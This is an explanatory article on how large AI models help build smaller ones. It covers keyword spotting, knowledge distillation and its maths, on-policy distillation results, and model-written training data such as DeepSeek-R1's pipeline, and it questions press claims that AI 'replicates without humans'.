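# Using larger AI models to design and train smaller ones, and the first steps toward automated model design

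## How an AI model is built, and where a larger model can help

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers set during training, and only in small part from rules a programmer wrote. The largest models have hundreds of billions of these numbers and run in data centres, while the smallest have a few thousand and run on a chip that a coin-cell battery can power. Building small models has usually taken a lot of skilled work. Large models can now write text, label recordings and produce working code, so developers have started giving them some of this work.

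The idea reached a wide audience in December 2023, when Aizip, a Californian start-up, and researchers at MIT and several University of California campuses announced that large models had designed small ones "without human intervention". Fox News covered the announcement in *AI gives birth to AI*, with a headline about technology that could "replicate without humans". Aizip's chief executive, Yan Sun, called the work a first step towards "self-evolving AI".

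It is hard to judge how much of the work the large models did, and how much people still did, without knowing the steps in building a model. Even a very small model goes through nearly all of them.

### A model that listens for ten words

A phone that wakes at "Hey Siri" or "Hey Google" runs a small model that listens for the phrase all the time, a task called keyword spotting. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) explains that the model has to run on the device because streaming audio from every phone to a server all day would be very expensive and pose some risk to privacy. Warden, then at Google, built a public collection of recordings that anyone could use to train such a model.

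To define the task, Warden chose ten command words, including "yes", "stop" and "left". Warden also added two other possible answers, "unknown word" and "silence", because most of what a microphone picks up is not a command or even speech.

Next, volunteers recorded the data by reading words aloud into phones and laptops wherever they were, because studio recordings would have lacked the noise of real use. Software removed clips that were too quiet. Paid workers listened to the rest and typed the word they heard, and Warden dropped every clip where the typed word differed from the one on the speaker's screen. That left 105,829 clips from 2,618 speakers. Each clip has a label, the correct answer needed for training.

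The next choice is the architecture. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic: each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes them on. The architecture fixes how many layers there are, what each one computes and how they connect. It leaves the values of the weights open. Engineers also call the weights parameters, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. A good arrangement can save a great many of them. Bartoli, Bondini and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Efficiency in Keyword Spotting*, compared several networks on ten of Warden's words. Their own design scored 92.4% with 14,400 parameters, while a rival needed 54,200 to reach 92.9%. (The score, F1, counts both missed words and false alarms.)

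Training sets the weights. They start out random. The network receives a clip and returns a probability for each possible answer, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong it was. The usual choice is L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If the clip contains "stop" and the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30; at 0.9 it is 0.11. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight w, and the training program moves every weight a little way downhill:

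w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

The program repeats this many thousands of times on different clips. The factor η is the learning rate. If it is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss may rise, and if it is too small, training is slow. Theory gives only rough guidance on the right value, so developers try several. They do the same with other settings, such as how many clips to process at once.

When developers choose a model's settings by its scores on certain clips, those scores overstate how well it will do on new ones. Warden therefore published one list of clips for tuning and another for the final measurement alone. His baseline network scored 88.2% on the final test. He also trained the same network on an earlier, smaller version of the collection. On that version's test clips, the network scored 85.4% when trained on the old data and 89.7% when trained on the new, so better data raised accuracy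 by more than four points without any change to the architecture.

The baseline model did much worse in the same paper when Warden played it ten minutes of continuous audio, correctly identifying only 46% of the words. The standard test uses short clips, each cut so that the word is near the middle, but a microphone in a kitchen picks up continuous sound.

The last step is deployment. Bartoli and colleagues stored each weight as an 8-bit whole number, which takes one byte, so the weights of the 14,400-parameter network fit in about 14 kilobytes. They then measured delay and energy on three chips. The architecture that did worst on two of them did not do worst on the third, which has a built-in accelerator for neural networks, so a designer who chooses the architecture before the chip may have to change it later. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021) set up an industry-standard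 test for such systems that measures accuracy, delay and energy together.

### The same stages in a language model

A language model works on text that a program has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is first trained to predict the next token. Because the text already contains the right answer, developers can train on trillions of tokens without paying anyone to label them. The resulting base model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, and may well follow a question with another question. Developers then make it useful through post-training, typically with example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. An agent is a finished model run in a loop with tools, so that it can write code, run it, read the results and continue from there.

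Hugging Face, a company that hosts and publishes open models, has documented one such project in unusual detail. According to its *SmolLM3* (2025), the team trained a model of 3 billion parameters on 11.2 trillion tokens, using 384 GPUs (the processors that do most AI training) for 24 days. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), also from Hugging Face, describes the experiments that preceded this run. The team started with a known architecture, Meta's Llama, and tested one change at a time, keeping it only if a proxy run supported it. A proxy run is a short or small training run that stands in for the real one. For these, the team trained either the full model on 100 billion tokens or a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion. It ran more than 100 of these trials, which, together with debugging and one forced restart, used 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

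So more than a third of the computing went to finding out what to do. Automation could most plausibly take over this trial and error, which is hard to shortcut. The team warns that scientific papers can make small models worse, even though they look like excellent training text. Training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because encyclopedia prose is easier to predict, but the resulting model isn't necessarily more capable. The team therefore judged its trials on test questions as well as on the loss.

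Some language models cost much less. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a small chat model in about four hours on eight rented GPUs, for roughly $100. The model can hold a conversation, though Willison calls a sample of its output only "almost coherent".

### Why anyone wants a small model

Large models are more capable, and anyone with an internet connection can use one, but relying on them has practical drawbacks. *TinyLLM* (2025) lists network delay, the need for a constant connection, the risk to private data, running costs and the price of GPUs. *MedPsy* (2026) notes that patient records fall under strict legal rules, and that a capable medical model of 27 billion parameters needs tens of gigabytes of memory, too much for the devices on which the records could stay. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) points out that even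 when a model runs on the device, logs and poorly secured disks can still leak data.

Sensors have physical limits, and no language model of ordinary size will fit on their chips. *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (2022) reports that such a chip costs $5 to $10 and can run on a coin-cell battery for months or even years.

"Small" models therefore range from thousands of parameters to billions. The keyword spotters that Bartoli and colleagues tested have between 4,600 and about 56,000. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* includes a language model with 360 million parameters, which takes an estimated 120 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop processor to extract one set of facts from a text. The compact language model that Apple announced for its devices in 2026 has 3 billion. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) found no agreed upper limit, with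 published definitions stopping anywhere from 5 to 10 billion. For comparison, GLM-5.2, a large open model that *A New Generation Studies AI, Apple's Recipe for On-Device Models* describes, has 753 billion parameters, about fifty million times as many as the 14,400-parameter network.

Small models are also less reliable than large ones. *Less Is More* (2026) describes putting language models in a mobile game, where they only had to write short hints about known words. When asked for an answer in a fixed format, a phone-sized model might stop partway through or translate the field names into another language, and the developers had to write a lot of extra code to catch such errors. Much of the interest in using large models to build small ones comes from the hope of making small models more reliable without making them bigger.

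### Five places where a larger model can enter

A larger model can contribute to the stages above in five ways.

1. Its outputs can serve as the thing to learn. In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, to reproduce what a larger one, the teacher, puts out, either its probabilities or its text. Apple's vice president of AI, whom *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes, called the company's 2026 models "distillation-based", with Google's Gemini as the larger model in question.
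2. It can write or label the training data. Examples that a model produced, as opposed to ones collected from people or the world, go by the name of synthetic data.
3. Its own weights can become the small model. Developers remove parts of the large network, which they call pruning, and usually train what remains a little further.
4. It can propose an architecture, for instance by writing the code for a new network, which a separate program then trains and scores.
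5. It can work as an agent and carry out the stages itself. Fortune (2026) describes one that Karpathy built to adjust a small model and its training process, all of it contained in 630 lines of code.

The first two overlap when a student trains on text that a larger model wrote. Authors then choose between the two descriptions largely out of habit.

A large model can teach a smaller one, design it, or run the process that builds it. This list separates the three roles, which news reports often confuse. SmolLM3 is a clear case of teaching alone. Hugging Face lacked examples of step-by-step reasoning for everyday conversation, so it had Qwen3-32B, a model about ten times larger from the Chinese company Alibaba, write them. People chose the architecture and ran the training. A language model might also design without teaching, by proposing a network that then learns entirely from recordings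 with human labels, like Warden's. An agent might run every stage but use a standard architecture and public data, so that it neither designs nor teaches. In pruning, the large model has none of these roles, because it is only what gets cut down to make the smaller one.

The Fox News headline used the word "replicate", which would be a fourth and far stronger claim. Within two sentences, Business Insider went from describing models that "create" small tools to describing models that "essentially replicate automatically". A network that recognises ten words is not a copy of the language model that helped make it, and it cannot help make another network.

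### Five questions about full automation

"Fully automated" is harder to pin down, because it can be true of the labour and false of the decisions. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (2020), a survey of automated machine learning, sorted existing tools into seven levels according to which steps they automated. The top level includes formulating the task itself, and in 2020 the survey had no system to put there. The scale is useful, but it counts steps. Software can perform every step from data to deployment inside limits that a person drew beforehand. Five questions bring those limits out:

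- Who chose the goal?
- Who chose the data source?
- Who chose the search space, meaning the set of designs that the system was able to consider?
- Who chose the evaluator, the fixed test or metric that decides which design to keep?
- Who chose the final model?

A person made every choice in building Warden's keyword spotter. Who made each choice starts to matter when a large model does much of the work. If the large model wrote the training data, somebody still chose that model as the source, and the data includes its mistakes. If it searched for an architecture, it could find only those in the search space. For example, a program that varies only the number and width of layers can't find a different kind of layer.

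The evaluator probably needs the most scrutiny. An automatic search that kept whichever network did best on Warden's neatly cut clips would be guided by the 88.2% on those clips and not by the 46% on continuous audio. It would keep improving the first number, and the second might or might not improve with it.

Choosing the final model is sometimes a formality, but for SmolLM3 it involved a repair. Post-training had raised most of the model's scores while damaging its performance on long documents. The team traced the damage to an earlier stage of training and repaired it by averaging the weights of two versions, 90% from the post-trained model and 10% from an older checkpoint that still handled long documents well. An automated pipeline could make the same repair if someone had included long-document tests in its evaluator and weight averaging in its search space.

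## Training a small model to match a large model's outputs

A large model can help a small one most directly by serving as its teacher. A training label gives only the right answer, while a trained network gives a probability to every possible answer. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) uses the example of a picture of a BMW. A good network gives the picture a very small probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller probability of being a carrot. These small probabilities contain much of what the network has learned about which things resemble each other, and distillation trains the small model to match them.

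### The method, step by step

The last layer of a network produces one score for each possible answer, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of answer i, the sum runs over all the answers j, and T is a setting called the temperature. T is normally 1. A higher temperature pulls the probabilities closer together.

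Suppose a teacher model trained for keyword spotting receives audio of someone saying "stop" and gives "stop" a score of 4, "up" a score of 2 and "yes" a score of 0.

| Target for the student | "stop" | "up" | "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher at T = 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Teacher at T = 4 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The label treats "up" and "yes" as equally wrong. The teacher's probabilities show that this recording sounds more like "up" than "yes", perhaps because both the correct word and "up" end in the same consonant. At T = 1, the probabilities for "up" and "yes" are small and have little effect on training. At T = 4, the student has to get all three words' probabilities about right.

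For each training example, the program runs the teacher at the chosen temperature and records its probabilities. It then runs the student on the same example, measures how far the student is from both the teacher and the true label, and adjusts the student's weights. The teacher's weights stay fixed. The combined loss is

L = (1 − λ) × [−ln q_y] + λ × T² × KL(p ‖ q)

The first part is the ordinary loss, where q_y is the probability the student gives to the true answer y at temperature 1. In the second part, p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, both at temperature T. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i), which is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they become more different. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two parts.

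Suppose a student gives scores of 4, 0 and 2, with the scores for "up" and "yes" swapped. Its ordinary loss is 0.14, the same as if it had them right, but the second part of the loss penalises the mistake. The divergence from the teacher is 0.20 at T = 1. At T = 4 it is 0.06, and multiplying by T² = 16 gives 0.97, so the mistake counts nearly five times as much as at T = 1.

The factor T² compensates for the smaller slopes that training follows at higher temperatures. The slope of the soft part with respect to a student's score is (q_i − p_i)/T. At high temperatures, q_i − p_i itself shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, so the slope falls roughly as 1/T². Multiplying by T² keeps the balance between the two parts roughly the same when developers try different temperatures. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the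 teacher's outputs.

They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then repeated the training with every 3 removed from the smaller network's training images. It missed 133 of the 1,010 3s in the test, but after they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of them. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

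The idea of transferring one model's knowledge to another is older than distillation. Rich Caruana and his collaborators compressed an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, into a single small model, and Hinton and colleagues credit them with pioneering the strategy. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) describes distillation as similar in principle to Caruana's method. Caruana's group matched the raw scores directly, which is what distillation does in the limit of a very high temperature.

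### Distilling a language model

At each position in a text, a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so the same loss applies token by token. The three common ways to use it differ in where the text comes from and how much of the teacher's output the student receives.

The simplest method is to train the student on text the teacher generates. The teacher answers a large set of prompts, and the student trains on the answers as if people had written them. SmolLM3 learned everyday reasoning this way. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's probabilities, because the samples still reflect them. A token that the teacher would choose 12% of the time appears in about 12% of its samples. Over enough text, the student sees the same distribution with more noise.

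Matching token probabilities gives the student the whole distribution at every position. The developer needs to run the teacher and read its probabilities, and the comparison is straightforward only if both models split text into the same tokens. Temperature matters less for language models than it did for digits. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (*Distillation Scaling Laws*, 2025) found that T = 1 gave the best students when they trained language models from scratch, and that leaving out the true next token (λ = 1) worked about as well as the best mixture. They suspect that earlier work favoured higher temperatures because it trained students on the same data repeatedly.

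Both methods usually train the student on good text that it did not write, but in use it has to continue its own text. Suppose that a student strays from anything the teacher would write at one token in 500. It then has an 18% chance of straying at least once in a 100-token answer, and a 70% chance in a 600-token answer. Once it strays, it is in a situation that its training never covered, which makes another mistake more likely. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions that a novice will rarely reach. The company, which sells tools for training models, also warns that a student can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

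On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe it as a way to close the gap between fixed demonstrations and the situations a model meets in use. One round goes as follows:

1. The student answers a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher reads each answer and computes the probability that it would have given to every token in it. This takes a single pass, much less work than writing an answer.
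3. Each token gets a score, ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).
4. The program makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The updated student then writes the next batch.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.30. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is +0.59. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, but the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The tokens that began a wrong line of thought received the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because the teacher would also have given it a high probability after the preceding text.

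This feedback is much more detailed than what a model gets from reinforcement learning, where it tries many answers and is rewarded for the successful ones. If a student model trained with reinforcement learning writes 600 tokens and gets the sum wrong, it learns only that something in those tokens was bad.

### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence depends on which model comes first. Forward KL, KL(teacher ‖ student), weights each token by the teacher's probability, so the penalty is large when the student gives low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher), weights by the student's probability instead, and heavily penalizes giving high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher.

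A student too small to copy its teacher exactly has to approximate it, and the direction of the KL divergence used in training affects how. For example, suppose a teacher assigns a probability of 0.49 to each of two good continuations and 0.02 to a bad one. One possible student spreads its probability across all three, while another puts most of it on one of the good ones.

| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
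|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Training with forward KL would favour the student that spreads its probability across all the kinds of continuation the teacher produces, even though it writes a bad continuation a third of the time. Reverse KL favours the student that covers only half of those kinds but whose continuations are nearly always good.

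Developers usually compute forward KL on the teacher's text and reverse KL on the student's, because each can then be estimated from the tokens in that text. Most comparisons of on-policy distillation with older methods have therefore changed both the source of the text and the direction of the KL. When the full probabilities are available, developers can use either direction with either text.

### How well on-policy distillation works

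Results from Alibaba's Qwen3 models drew attention to the method. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), only the largest models went through all four stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning. The small ones learned from the large ones, using about a tenth of the GPU-hours. The later *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same method in two phases. The student first trains on text from its teachers, then generates its own text and learns to match the teachers' probabilities on it.

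Thinking Machines Lab reprints the comparison for the model with 8 billion parameters. After training on text from its teachers, the model scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition problems for American high-school students. Reinforcement learning raised that to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. However, distillation relied on teachers that had already gone through compute-intensive reinforcement learning of their own.

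The company then tried something similar, training an 8-billion-parameter base model on a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts. The model scored 60% on AIME'24, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised that to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% with more teacher answers instead would have taken 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute. The lower figure assumes the answers have already been published, while the higher one includes the compute needed to generate them. Both figures extrapolate a trend from 400,000 prompts to 2 million, without a training run at that size. The company also calculated the teacher's compute as if it had 32 billion parameters, although the teacher it used had 8 billion and performed slightly better. This makes the estimate conservative in one respect, but the extrapolation is the larger source of uncertainty.

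None of this isolates the effect of having the student write the text. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tried to do so in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, separately varying who wrote the text, the direction of the KL and the learning rate. The best setting with student-written text averaged 72%, and the best with teacher-written text averaged 73%. Across all combinations, results ranged from 71 to 73% with forward KL and from 35 to 72% with reverse KL.

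They also tested the belief that on-policy training protects a model's existing knowledge. At the lower learning rate, average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points, regardless of the source of the training text. At the higher rate, the averages fell by 11 to 14 points.

On-policy text did help in one case, on Countdown, an arithmetic task in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Among students trained on three-number puzzles, those that learned from their own text did 10 to 15% better on four-number puzzles. This advantage did not reliably last through a later round of reinforcement learning. The answers in these experiments were also short, averaging about 100 tokens, which left little room for errors to compound. On maths problems whose answers averaged 622 tokens, on-policy distillation with reverse KL performed best, but each setting was run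 only once.

In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the standard method with a variant in which the student writes its answers once, before training starts, and learns from that fixed set throughout. They tested 17 pairs of models with between 1.5 and 235 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition maths problems for three of the pairs. "Overlap" is the share of tokens that appear in both models' 64 most likely choices, averaged over the untrained student's answers.

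| Student and teacher | Overlap | Student before | On-policy | Fixed student text | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B from Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 9.0 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B from Qwen3-30B | 62.5% | 18.3 | 44.9 | 57.4 | 62.1 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 from its maths specialist | 89.3% | 67.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.4 |

The fixed set did better on 14 of the 17 pairs, and training with it was up to 11.4 times faster. It tended to help more when the teacher and student overlapped less at the start. Zhao and colleagues think that a student unlike its teacher drifts during training, giving longer answers and correcting itself repeatedly. The teacher would then be scoring the kind of text it would never produce, for which the teacher's probabilities are unreliable.

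The result is a little weaker than the headline number. Two of the 14 wins are by less than a quarter of a point when averaged over training. The on-policy runs in the table allowed answers of up to 16,384 tokens, and long answers were part of the reason those runs did worse. When both methods were limited to 4,096 tokens, the gap for the smallest student at the end of training was 9.5 points instead of 13.6, which is still large. If the student starts as a base model, its answers are so poor that the fixed set does worse than the on-policy method.

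Zhao and colleagues also report that fixed student text works better than fixed teacher text, which seems to contradict Piskorz and colleagues. But Zhao and colleagues used reverse KL for both kinds of text, and Piskorz and colleagues found that objective unreliable on text the student didn't write. The two results are compatible if forward KL is the right choice for teacher text.

On current evidence, distillation of any kind takes far less compute than reinforcement learning to give a small model abilities that a larger one already has. Having the student write fresh text at every step is probably worth the extra compute when answers are long and the two models are already similar. Developers, or an automated pipeline, could measure the overlap between the models before starting a long training run.

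### When the teacher's cost counts

The comparisons so far concern post-training, where the teacher exists and the student can already write. Developers also use distillation to train a model from scratch, and there the published results had disagreed about whether it helps at all. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran a large study to settle when it does. Their teachers and students ranged from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, with up to 512 billion tokens of training text, and they fitted one formula to the results:

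L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss on ordinary text and L_T is the teacher's; lower is better. N_S is the number of parameters in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach on the same number of tokens without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants that the fit determines.

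The last bracket describes how a bigger student trained on more text copies the teacher better, with diminishing returns. The middle part accounts for copying getting harder as the teacher gets better. The formula leaves out the teacher's size and the length of its training because Busbridge and colleagues found that neither improved the prediction once they knew the teacher's loss. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

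To decide whether distillation pays, they added up the computing. Let F be the work that a model does to process one token. Training takes about three times that, so the full bill is

3 × F_student × D_S + F_teacher × D_S + 3 × F_teacher × D_T

for training the student, running the teacher to get its probabilities, and training the teacher on D_T tokens in the first place. As a rough example, take a student with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens, and a teacher with 7 billion that trained on 140 billion. If the work per token is proportional to size, running the teacher costs 2.3 times as much as training the student, and training the teacher costs 49 times as much.

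When Busbridge and colleagues counted the computing used to train the teacher, ordinary training gave a student with a lower loss than distillation did for the same total computing, at every size they considered. They point out that any other result would be odd, since it would mean that learning from a copy of the data works better than learning from the data itself. Ordinary training is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants one small model and has no teacher.

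When a teacher already existed, or when the computing used to train it was spread over many students, distillation produced better students than ordinary training did, up to a certain amount of computing. Beyond that amount, which was higher for larger students, ordinary training caught up. So distillation gets a student to a given quality sooner, but doesn't raise the limit on what a model of its size can learn. Apple's use of Gemini as a teacher for its 2026 models meets the first condition, since Google had already built Gemini for other purposes.

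All of these results come from experiments on English web text in which the student trained to match the teacher's full probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for students that train on text the teacher writes, but they did not test this.

### Why a better teacher can make a worse student

In these experiments, the best available teacher often didn't produce the best student. As the teacher improved, the student improved for a while, then stopped, and eventually got worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The formula accounts for it because a better teacher lowers the first term, L_T, but raises the factor that stands for the difficulty of copying.

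Busbridge and colleagues prove that the effect occurs in a simplified mathematical setting, and a small example shows why. Suppose a target has 100 separate components, each of size 1, and a teacher's total size (the square root of the sum of the squares) cannot exceed 5. A teacher that can represent only 25 components reproduces those exactly, since √25 = 5. A teacher that can represent all 100 has to shrink each one to 0.5, but it is the better model overall, with an error of 5.0 compared with 8.7 for the first teacher.

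A student that can represent only the first 25 learns them at full size from the weaker teacher, with an error of 8.7. It learns the same 25 at half size from the stronger teacher, and its error rises to 9.0. The stronger teacher uses part of its budget on things this student can't represent, which leaves less for the 25 the student can learn.

Real networks have no such neat budget, so this only illustrates how the gap could arise and may not be the whole explanation. In a second experiment with small networks on an artificial puzzle, a large teacher became less useful to a small student just by training on more data. The teacher's usefulness therefore depends on how much better it has learned the problem than the student could, not on its size alone.

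*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes small students that learn step-by-step reasoning better from a weaker teacher's short explanations than from a stronger teacher's long ones, and recommends choosing the teacher to suit the student. This takes trial runs with several teachers, and comparisons of distillation with other methods tend not to count those runs.

### When a student can surpass its teacher

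A student trained only to match its teacher's outputs reaches zero loss when it reproduces them exactly, including the mistakes. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student inherits its teacher's biases even when the text it trains on has none.

Students outperform their teachers in some experiments, though several of the margins are too small to mean much. For example, the Nemotron student in the table scored 0.2 points above its teacher on one of the four problem sets and below it on average. A student generally needs something its teacher lacked to outperform it clearly.

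A model can learn from several teachers. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks, then distilled their averaged predictions into one network the same size as each of the ten. The distilled network classified 60.8% of short slices of sound correctly, compared with 61.1% for the ten together and 58.9% for a single network trained in the usual way.

Busbridge and colleagues also trained students larger than their teachers. Some reached a lower loss than their teacher, even though they were trained only on its probabilities, without true labels. The paper's formula can't produce a student loss below the teacher's, because every term it adds to L_T is positive. One plausible reason for the result is that a capable student learns the regular part of a weak teacher's predictions more easily than the erratic part. The result is of little use for getting a small model from a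 large one.

Training on new data can also help a student outperform its teacher. Thinking Machines Lab trained a general assistant on internal company documents, which raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 36% but made it worse at following instructions. The lab then used the original assistant as a teacher to restore that ability. The retrained model scored 41% on the document questions, more than twice its teacher's score, and came within two points of the teacher on following instructions. In a related method, which *MInTRL* (2026) describes as self-distillation, a model given extra information in its prompt teaches the same model without that information.

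The last route is to train the student with a signal of success. True labels are the simplest such signal, since they push the student towards the right answer where the teacher is wrong. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tries to derive a signal from the models themselves. It compares the teacher with a reference model, such as the same teacher before reinforcement learning, and pushes the student further in the direction the teacher moved. That direction is only a guess about what is better, and it will be wrong wherever the teacher's training made it worse.

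*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that a student with 0.6 billion parameters outperformed a teacher with 8 billion on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A student trained with ordinary on-policy distillation improved at first, but its performance collapsed midway through training and never caught up with the teacher's. The task is narrow, and the teacher solved only 64.5% of the puzzles, which left plenty of room for a student to do better.

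When answers can be checked, reinforcement learning can reward a model directly for correct ones, but the model has to find them by trial and error. Thinking Machines Lab measured how much of the training is spent on this search. It trained a base model with 70 steps of reinforcement learning on maths problems, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached its teacher's score in fewer than 10 steps.

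## Training data written or labelled by a larger model

The simplest form of distillation trains a student on text that its teacher wrote. The training is ordinary. Most of the effort goes into producing the text and deciding how much of it to keep, and mistakes at that stage carry over to the student.

### Labelling, rewriting and inventing

A large model can supply varying amounts of each training example. At one extreme, it only labels real inputs. For example, a large speech-recognition model could transcribe Warden's recordings, as his paid workers did. Some labels would be wrong, but the recordings would still have the accents and background noise of real use.

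In rewriting, the model turns a real document into cleaner or better organised text, such as an encyclopedia-style article or a series of questions and answers. The facts still come from the document, except where the model gets one wrong.

A model can also generate whole examples from a short instruction. This can supply cases that nobody has recorded, so developers use synthetic speech when they lack recordings of a keyword. However, the examples cover only what the model tends to produce. A model asked for a thousand customer complaints, for instance, will probably write many about late parcels.

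Many datasets combine these methods. In a typical maths example, the question and the final answer are real, and a model writes the reasoning that connects them.

### A pipeline from questions to training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large pipeline of this kind. R1 is a model with 671 billion parameters, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that writes out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples to train R1 itself, then used them to train much smaller students. With the routine cleaning that any such pipeline needs, the process goes as follows:

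1. Developers collect seed prompts, the questions for the teacher to answer. DeepSeek favoured questions with checkable answers, including 7,655 problems from two programming-competition sites.
2. The teacher answers each question several times. In this case the teacher was an intermediate version of R1.
3. Programs or other models check the answers and discard the wrong ones. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read.
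4. The developers remove duplicates, along with any question that also appears in the tests they plan to use.
5. The student trains on what remains, with the same next-token loss as any language model.

Keeping only the teacher's correct answers gives the student better examples than the teacher usually produces, but it also skews the training set towards easy problems. Suppose that the teacher writes eight answers to each problem. If it solves a hard problem 20% of the time, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the eight is right. That problem contributes fewer than two examples on average, while one that the teacher solves 90% of the time contributes about seven, unless the developers cap the number per problem.

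Comparing a model's answers with known ones is the easiest check, but it can miss bad reasoning. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess passes a quarter of the time.

Programs are easier to check because a computer can run them against unit tests, which are sample inputs with known correct outputs. The competition sites keep their tests private, so DeepSeek had an older model write code that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek then chose among these using programs that people had submitted to the sites. It removed invalid tests by checking them against correct submissions, then picked the tests that exposed errors in incorrect ones.

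When no simple rule could decide whether an answer was correct, DeepSeek used another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, as a judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the new answer, and returned "correct" or "incorrect". DeepSeek found this dependable for answers of a phrase or a sentence, but much less so for long or open-ended writing. The order and length of responses can also bias a model's judgement. For a separate dataset in which DeepSeek-V3 chose the better of two responses, the company repeated each comparison four times with the responses in random order, kept only the pairs with a clear difference, and made sure that the chosen and rejected responses were about equally long.

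Duplicates in the training data waste computation and encourage the student model to memorise. Test questions left in the training data are worse, because they inflate the scores developers use to judge the student. Developers usually look for these questions by searching for long runs of words that a training example and a test question share. This search misses paraphrases, which a model produces in large numbers when it rewrites text.

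The table gives the final contents of DeepSeek's set.

| Subject | Examples | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

That comes to about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the text Hugging Face used to train SmolLM3. Human annotators still rewrote samples of the model's reasoning in a more natural style, for another model to imitate, and checked the results. They also checked reasoning that a model had written for general questions, which no program could check.

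### DeepSeek's small students

DeepSeek trained six students on these examples. Four were Qwen models from Alibaba, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two were Llama models from Meta, with 8 and 70 billion. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the students learned to imitate R1's outputs and had no reinforcement learning of their own.

DeepSeek tested whether a small model could learn as much without a teacher by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps. The distilled model of the same size did better on every test. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) gives average scores of 71.55 for the distilled model and 58.45 for the one trained directly with reinforcement learning. Mistral made a similar comparison with a 24-billion-parameter model and found a much smaller gap, 60.71 against 58.91. Neither comparison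 accounts for the resources used to train the teacher.

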